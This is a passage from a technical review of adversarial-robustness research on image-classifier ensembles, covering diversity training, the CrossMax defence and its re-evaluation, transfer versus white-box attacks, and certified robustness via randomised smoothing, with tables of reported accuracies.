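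The more likely reason is that the two groups trained very different TRS networks. Yu and colleagues' TRS ensembles classified only 69% to 73% of unaltered images correctly, compared with more than 90% for nearly all their ADP, GAL and DVERGE ensembles. The TRS ensembles in the LOTOS experiments reached 94.4%, though with larger members. TRS should also smooth the losses over a wider area when it searches farther from each training image. Guo and colleagues generated training examples with ten steps of 0.008 each, enough to cover the whole test budget. Their version may also have trained on adversarial examples, since they group TRS with adversarially trained ensembles when they compare training times. This is weak evidence, because they put PDD in the same group after describing it elsewhere as non-adversarial. Exchanging the trained networks and running the same attacks on both would settle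 the matter. Until then, the 32.6% result applies only to one set of TRS networks.

The two papers' results also differ on which attack is stronger. In Guo and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, AutoAttack did at least as well as MORA on all five defences, and it found many adversarial examples for PDD that MORA missed. Yu and colleagues had found the opposite for an extended version of PDD on CIFAR-100, where accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.01 was 9.2% under AutoAttack and 0.6% under MORA. A careful evaluation would run both attacks and count an image as robust only if both fail.

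Ranking defences at a single perturbation budget can mislead even when the attacks are good. In Yu and colleagues' tests, an ensemble of five GAL members did better than one of five TRS members at a budget of 0.01 (16.1% against 12.5%) but very slightly worse at 0.02. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Frontiers* that such changes in ranking are common among defences in general. Moving the budget away from its standard value shifted 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places under the $\ell_2$ norm. They recommend attacks that search for the smallest successful change to each image, because the sizes of those changes give robust accuracy at every budget.

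They also point out that AutoAttack alone cannot show whether a high score reflects a strong defence or a weak attack. They therefore compare each attack with the best result from a large pool of attacks. This gives a better estimate, though every attack in the pool could still miss an adversarial example.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) built an ensemble inside one network. They observed that when an attack causes a network to misclassify a dog as a car, its intermediate layers still respond mostly as they would to a dog. So they attached a small classifier to each of several layers and combined the predictions. The network also receives each image at four resolutions at once, with random noise, shifts and colour changes.

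CrossMax replaces averaging logits, which would let an attacker decide the result by fooling one predictor so strongly that it outweighed the rest. CrossMax prevents this in three steps. It first subtracts each predictor's highest score from all of that predictor's scores. It then subtracts from each class's scores the highest score that any predictor now gives that class. Finally, it outputs the third-highest remaining score for each class, or the median if the predictors are separate networks.

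"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training. CrossMax, its method for combining predictions, also seemed to help ordinary ensembles. With ten separate ResNet-18s at 6/255, it gave 17 times the robust accuracy of standard averaging on CIFAR-10.

The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence makes gradients hard for an attacker to use, because each class's score depends on only a few predictors at a time, and those predictors change as the attack proceeds. Random noise also changes the gradient at every step. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, checked for this problem by retraining the final layer so that every image had an adversarial example close by. The original attack found these examples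 only 60% of the time.

They then trained the defence with the released code and attacked it at 8/255. Each PGD row in the table adds to the attack in the row above it.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed with plain averaging instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradient averaged over many random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
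| More steps and draws, and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The row for plain averaging is the most informative for other ensembles. The attacker computed images on a version of the network without CrossMax, and these worked much better against the real defence than images computed on the defence itself. So CrossMax had mostly been obstructing the attack. Nobody has shown that the same is true of the ten separate ResNet-18s, but their result needs a similar test before anyone relies on it.

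These figures come from 100 test images, so sampling alone gives an uncertainty of about three percentage points. They replace the results from the first version of the evaluation, which reported accuracy near zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured the budget in each round from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error and now save the finished images and check them with a separate program.

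Fort tested a larger version of the defence with a correctly limited attack, measured more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, and described the figure as preliminary. This does not contradict the corrected 13.6%, because both the network and the attack were different. Both figures are well below the original 48%.

Fort also argues that some successful attacks should not count as failures of the network. He showed a lecture audience two altered images and a short list of classes to choose from. The network classified the first image, originally a house, as a road, and the second, originally a sea, as a mountain. The audience mostly chose the same classes. If an altered image looks like a road to people as well, it is debatable whether "house" is still the right answer. But two images and a short list are weak evidence, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations had a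 recognisable meaning.

### Whether transfer attacks are the realistic threat

Defenders of diversity can reply that few attackers have an ensemble's weights. Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues make this argument for LOTOS. Whether the attacker has the weights can greatly change how robust a method appears. Kariyappa and Qureshi's ensemble of five GAL networks kept 50.0% accuracy at a budget of 0.03 against adversarial examples made on another ensemble, while Guo and colleagues' ensemble of eight GAL networks fell to 0% at the same budget in a white-box test. These results can both be right, because only the second attack used the weights of the ensemble it targeted.

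Yu and colleagues concede that attackers may not have access to the gradients in practice. They defend white-box tests because a less informed attacker should not do better than a well-designed white-box attack, so the result is a lower bound on robustness. A defence with a high lower bound is safe to publish, whereas one that scores zero relies entirely on the attacker's lack of information.

Keeping the weights secret is not enough, because an attacker can train a substitute, and the choice of substitute matters a great deal. Substitutes trained with DVERGE more than halved that method's accuracy under transfer attack, and clipped substitutes removed most of the benefit of clipping. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues consider attackers who are unaware of the defence useful only as a sanity check. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) similarly criticises the early tests of ADP for omitting an attacker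 who trains a synthetic model adapted to the defence. If ADP reduced transfer between networks, such an attack should fail too.

Attackers who can query the system can also attack it without a substitute model, for example by using Square Attack. *CARE* (2024), which examines ensembles in security applications, cites work in which attackers easily evaded decision tree ensembles by observing only the ensembles' decisions. It concludes that it remains unclear whether ensembles improve robustness in security applications.

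The defenders' argument therefore holds best for a service that keeps its weights private, limits how often a user can query it and returns little more than the predicted class. The attacker must also be unable to train a close copy, which is hard to ensure when the training data and the defence are public. The argument does not hold for open-weight models or those that run on a user's device, where the user can extract the weights. For systems between these extremes, the relevant figure is robust accuracy against attacks built on substitutes trained with the same defence, combined with attacks that query the target directly.

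## Diversity combined with adversarial training and certification

Most diversity-based defences fail at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, but diversity could still be worth adding to adversarial training. Testing this requires training the same robust ensemble with and without a diversity term, and few papers report that comparison.

### Making members wrong in different ways

*On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning* proposes a training method, AdvEOAP, based on its decomposition of an ensemble's loss. AdvEOAP rewards ensemble members for favouring different wrong classes, as ADP does, but on adversarial examples instead of unaltered images.

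For a training image $x$ with label $y$, PGD first computes a separate adversarial example $x+\delta_j$ against each of the $N$ members. AdvEOAP then takes member $j$'s class probabilities on its own example, removes the true class and rescales the rest to add up to one, which gives a vector $\tilde p_j$. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix $A$, the diversity reward is

$$\Gamma = H\Big(\frac1N\sum_j \tilde p_j\Big) + \alpha \log\det(A^\top A) .$$

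The two terms play the same roles as in ADP, but the entropy $H$ now covers only the wrong classes. Apart from constant factors, training minimises

$$\sum_j \ell_j(x+\delta_j,\, y) - \lambda\,\Gamma ,$$

so each member learns to classify its own adversarial example correctly and, where it fails, to fail differently from the others. In the ideal solution that the paper derives, three members would divide CIFAR-10's nine wrong classes into three sets of three, so misled members would support different classes.

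One weakness is that the reward compares the members on different images, since each member has its own $\delta_j$. An attacker has to fool the ensemble with a single altered image, and members that disagree on separate images may still agree on that one.

Guo and colleagues trained ensembles of ResNet-20s with and without the reward and attacked them with Auto-PGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD used in AutoAttack. The CIFAR-10 ensemble had eight members, and the other two had three each.

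| Data and $\ell_\infty$ budget | Adversarial training only | With the diversity reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.2 | 93.5% | 94.9% | 1.4 |
| FashionMNIST, 0.05 | 80.3% | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | 50.8% | 52.0% | 1.2 |

(The paper also prints 81.2% for the second FashionMNIST result, but 81.5% matches its stated gain and its main results.) The gains are several times larger than the reported variation, so they are probably real. The reward adds only about 1% to the training time on CIFAR-10.

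Adversarial training matters far more than diversity. Under the same attack on CIFAR-10, ADP's accuracy was 0.0% without adversarial training and 44.2% with it. AdvEOAP reached 52.0%, 7.8 points above the adversarially trained ADP ensemble, but it was already 6.6 points ahead without its diversity reward. Most of its advantage over ADP therefore comes from how it trains the members, not from orthogonal predictions.

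The full AutoAttack lowered AdvEOAP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 further, to 47.9%. The paper doesn't report the full AutoAttack result for training without the reward, so the 1.2-point gain might be larger or smaller under this stronger attack. The gain is similar to the 0.8 points that the LOTOS penalty added to adversarially trained ResNet-18s under transfer attacks.

### Training on attacks against the whole ensemble

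In *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, Deng and Mu (2023) continue training an ensemble that already has a diversity term. Their method, iGAT (interactive global adversarial training), attacks the combined output and trains one member on each resulting image. It ranks the members by the probability they give to the true class and chooses among them at random, with each rank twice as likely as the next. In an ensemble of eight, the best member gets the image about half the time and the worst gets it 0.4% of the time. Members therefore tend to improve where they are already strongest. iGAT also penalises very confident predictions on images that the ensemble gets wrong.

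The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for eight ResNet-20s that average their probabilities. CLDL diversifies both predictions and gradients, and SoE uses the answer of its most confident member.

| Starting method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with iGAT | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 with iGAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 35.5% | 40.4% | 17.4% | 17.9% |
| DVERGE | 39.2% | 39.5% | 17.3% | 18.6% |
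| CLDL | 37.0% | 37.1% | 15.5% | 14.4% |
| SoE | 32.7% | 34.5% | 15.9% | 16.2% |

Only ADP on CIFAR-10 improved by more than two points. The abstract's "up to 17%" is a relative gain for the same ensemble under PGD, from 39.6% to 46.3%.

Deng and Mu did not test iGAT without the original diversity term, so their results do not show what that term contributes. They did vary how iGAT distributes images among the members. Under PGD, the ADP ensemble reached 46.3% with the normal rule, 42.6% when every member was equally likely to get an image, and 41.3% when the rule favoured the weakest members. Letting members specialise helped by almost four points, which is some evidence for a division of labour among robust members. But these figures come from PGD alone. Under AutoAttack, Guo and colleagues measured only 12.1% for iGAT with ADP, using the same number and type of networks at almost the same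 budget, and neither paper explains the difference.

Deng and Mu also prove that, under certain conditions, two networks together make fewer errors than one on pairs of similar images from different classes. If $p$ is the probability that a network confidently recognises one image of the pair but mistakes the other for the same class, the expected error is $1-p+\tfrac12p^2$ for one network and $1-3p^2+3p^3-\tfrac34p^4$ for two. At $p=0.5$ these are 62.5% and 57.8%. Two networks do better only when $p$ is above about 0.425, and the proof covers only two simple networks without convolutional layers.

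Zhang and colleagues proposed margin boosting in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022). It trains the ensemble members in sequence instead of together. Each new member is meant to strengthen the ensemble where the true class has the smallest lead over the other classes. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny describes margin boosting as a way to diversify the members but writes that it did not outperform the best earlier methods.

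Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*, use disagreement between members as a guide to which images matter most. When two of three members disagree about an image, the third has the deciding vote. Their method, Collaborative Ensemble Adversarial Training (CEAT), therefore makes that member train harder on the image. For member $a$, it adds the term

$$e^{\mu|h_b(\tilde x)-h_c(\tilde x)|}\;\|f_a(\tilde x)-f_a(x)\|^2$$

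to the usual loss, where $\tilde x$ is an adversarial example against the whole ensemble, $h_b$ and $h_c$ are the probabilities that the other two members give to the true class, and $f_a$ is member $a$'s output. The squared distance discourages the attack from changing that output. With $\mu=5$, the weight is 1 if the other members agree and about 55 if one gives the true class 90% and the other 10%. CEAT applies a similar weight to a term for unaltered images.

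The ablation used three ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 and 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031.

| Training | Unaltered images | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on joint attacks | 85.5% | 56.4% |
| With the distance term | 83.1% | 59.7% |
| With the distance term, weighted by disagreement | 84.0% | 60.5% |
| With both terms, unweighted | 85.3% | 58.4% |
| With both terms, weighted by disagreement | 85.7% | 59.3% |

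Weighting by disagreement adds 0.7 to 0.8 points, compared with 3.4 for the distance term alone. This gain may not come from choosing the right images, because the weight is never below 1 and so also makes the distance term stronger overall. A larger uniform weight might also have helped. CEAT uses the members' disagreements to decide which predictions to stabilise, but does not reward the members for disagreeing.

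In the same paper, plain adversarial training on joint attacks did better under PGD than any of the six rival ensemble methods, which scored between 42.6% and 51.4%. Li and colleagues used different optimisers for some of the rivals, so the comparison isn't fully controlled. But like the AdvEOAP results, it suggests that details of adversarial training can matter more than the diversity term. The full CEAT method scored 51.8% under AutoAttack.

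### Certified robustness

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation of an input within a given budget changes a model's output. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a certificate for that budget. A weak attack can inflate robust accuracy measured with that attack, but it cannot inflate certified accuracy, which is computed without an attack.

The papers below use randomised smoothing. Instead of classifying an image once, the smoothed model adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the image and returns the most common answer. If the base model gives that answer on noisy copies with probability at least $p_A > 1/2$, no change with Euclidean length below

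$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can alter the smoothed model's output. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The model estimates $p_A$ from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence, such as 99.9%, and not with complete certainty.

An ensemble can increase the certified radius by making the prediction more stable under noise. With $\sigma=0.5$, raising $p_A$ from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the radius from 0.42 to 0.64. Drawing more noise samples for a single network does not raise $p_A$ and only makes its estimate more precise. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2022) attributes the ensemble's benefit to averaging, which reduces variance. The members need to react somewhat differently to the noise, but they do not need orthogonal gradients.

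Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, connect certified robustness to gradients directly. Suppose an ensemble averages its members' probabilities and classifies $x$ correctly. For a particular wrong class, let $\bar m$ be the true class's average lead, $\bar g$ the gradient of that lead, and $\beta$ a limit on how fast each member's gradients can change. The ensemble is robust within radius $r$ if, for every wrong class,

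$$\|\bar g\| \le \frac{\bar m}{r} - \beta r ,$$

and it can be robust within $r$ only if

$$\|\bar g\| \le \frac{\bar m}{r} + \beta r .$$

Diverse gradients partly cancel, which makes $\|\bar g\|$ smaller, and confident correct predictions make $\bar m$ larger. When $\beta=0$, the two conditions are the same and the radius is $\bar m/\|\bar g\|$, as in the earlier linear model.

Curvature reduces the guaranteed benefit. If $\bar m=0.6$, $\beta=0.1$ and member gradients have length 0.5, a single member is guaranteed to be robust within a radius of 1.0, and three members with perpendicular gradients within 1.4. The guaranteed radius grows by a factor of 1.4, compared with 1.73 in the linear model. The second condition also allows the single member's true radius to be as large as 2.0, so the theorem does not prove that the ensemble is more robust in this example. Yang and colleagues describe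 diverse gradients and large margins as both sufficient and necessary, but the two conditions can give very different radii.

Ordinary networks have a very large $\beta$, so the paper uses probabilities averaged over Gaussian noise, for which $\beta$ is at most $2/\sigma^2$. Since $\bar m$ cannot exceed 1, the radius guaranteed with this value of $\beta$ is at most $\sigma/\sqrt2$. For $\sigma=1$ this limit is about 0.71, much less than the radii of 1.5 and 2.0 at which the method does best. The theorem therefore motivates the training, but the certificates come from the randomised smoothing formula.

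Diversity Regularized Training (DRT) adds two terms to the loss for every pair of ensemble members that both classify the noisy image correctly. One penalises the length of the sum of their margin gradients, and the other rewards large margins. The table compares networks that also had adversarial training adapted to smoothing, and its ensembles have three members.

| Data and radius | Single network | Plain ensemble | Ensemble with DRT |
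|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0 | 68.9% | 71.8% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 54.4% | 57.8% | 60.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.5 | 21.9% | 24.2% | 30.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.0 | 15.7% | 16.0% | 20.3% |
| ImageNet, 0 | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.8% |
| ImageNet, 1.5 | 37.2% | 38.6% | 38.8% |
| ImageNet, 3.0 | 20.4% | 22.0% | 23.2% |

On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1.5, plain averaging adds 2.3 points and DRT adds another 6.1. DRT's gain is much larger than that from the diversity component of AdvEOAP or CEAT, and a stronger attack cannot undo it. On ImageNet, DRT adds little at large radii and loses more than five points at radius zero.

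Not all of DRT's gain comes from diversity. Two gradients of length $G$ with cosine $c$ have a sum of length $G\sqrt{2+2c}$. Training can shorten that sum by 18% either by lowering the cosine from 0.5 to 0 or by making both gradients 18% shorter without changing their directions. Yang and colleagues report that the gradient term matters most at large radii, but this result does not separate the effect of direction from that of length. They also adapted ADP and GAL to smoothing, and DRT's certified accuracy at large radii was 6 to 10 points higher than that of the adapted methods.

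### Varying the noise between members

In *CEAR*, Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026) try to create diversity through the training noise. CEAR trains five networks to copy the softened probabilities of teacher networks, using a different degree of softening for each. It also varies the standard deviation of the training noise between 0.5 and 1.5 times its base value. It then combines the networks' outputs, using either the geometric median of their probabilities or weights based on each network's certified accuracy.

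The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with weighted voting. SWEEN is an earlier weighted ensemble of smoothed networks.

| Test noise $\sigma$ and radius | Single network | SWEEN | CEAR, fixed noise | CEAR, varied noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, radius 0 | 76% | 77% | 79% | 76% |
| 0.25, radius 0.5 | 37% | 46% | 47% | 49% |
| 1.0, radius 1.0 | 11% | 16% | 15% | 20% |
| 1.0, radius 2.0 | 1% | 4% | 4% | 8% |

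Training with varied noise improves certified accuracy at large radii but can lower it at small ones. The effect also depends on the voting rule. With the geometric median and $\sigma=0.5$, varied noise lowered certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 25% to 17%. Sadig and colleagues attribute the gains to diversity, but training with stronger noise might make each network more stable individually. Testing a single network trained with varied noise would help distinguish these explanations.

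Some of the published figures also need checking. On TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, the single network's reported certified accuracy rises from 7% at radius 0.4 to 9% at radius 0.5. This is impossible for one model, because a certificate for the larger radius also covers the smaller one.

CEAR's best CIFAR-10 result at radius 1.0 is 25%, well below DRT's 39.5% and even the 34.8% that Yang and colleagues report for a single adversarially trained network. Different training settings may explain part of the gap, as CEAR's single-network baseline was also weaker than theirs. CEAR's improvement over its own baselines does not show that it is the strongest certified ensemble.

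### Ensembles and single robust networks

The clearest evidence that diversity helps ensembles of robust networks comes from combining different kinds of adversarial training. In *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020) used standard PGD training and two variants with different loss functions, TRADES and MART. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.03, single networks trained with these methods had accuracies of 46.9%, 54.1% and 54.9%, respectively, under AutoAttack. For voting ensembles, they adapted AutoAttack so that each step targets the member closest to misclassifying the input, among those that still classify it correctly.

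| Three voting members | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Three TRADES networks | 54.9% |
| Two TRADES networks and one PGD network | 56.0% |
| One of each kind | 57.3% |

Replacing a TRADES network with a PGD network improved the vote, although the PGD network was seven points weaker by itself. Perturbations computed by PGD on two TRADES networks had an average cosine similarity of 0.49, compared with 0.20 for a TRADES and a PGD network. Greater diversity therefore more than made up for the weaker member. These tests predate MORA, which was especially effective against voting ensembles, so the gain needs checking with that attack. Averaging the logits of one network of each kind did not show the same benefit, as the ensemble kept only 51.9% accuracy under attack, less than its TRADES or MART member alone.

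Devvrit and colleagues then tested all 35 combinations of three networks from a pool of seven. The best combination kept 59.8%, only 2.2 percentage points more than its strongest member, and it had to run three networks for every prediction.

Single networks have since improved by much more than that. The best RobustBench model in Bunzel's comparison keeps 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Under attacks of almost the same size, CEAT's ensemble keeps 51.8% and AdvEOAP's 47.9%. The comparison is unfair in computation, though, because the ensembles consist of ResNet-20s, which are very small networks. A fair test would give a single network the same total training and prediction time as the ensemble, and none of these AutoAttack results includes such a test.

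Certified results come closer to such a test. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling*, which introduced SWEEN, finds that a few small networks can perform about as well as one large network. Yang and colleagues report that DRT without adversarial training takes about half as long to train as adversarial training adapted to smoothing. The next table compares a three-member DRT ensemble, trained without adversarial training, with two single networks on CIFAR-10. MACER trains a network to increase its certified radius directly, without generating adversarial examples.

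| Radius | DRT ensemble, no adversarial training | Single network, adversarially trained | Single network, MACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.5% | 68.9% | 79.5% |
| 0.5 | 57.9% | 54.4% | 55.6% |
| 1.0 | 34.2% | 34.8% | 35.0% |
| 1.5 | 24.9% | 21.9% | 23.4% |
| 2.0 | 16.4% | 15.7% | 17.5% |

The DRT ensemble is much more accurate than the adversarially trained network on unaltered images and about as good or better at larger radii. But at these radii it is at most about two points ahead of the single MACER network, apart from a 2.3-point lead at 0.5, and it needs three networks for each prediction instead of one.
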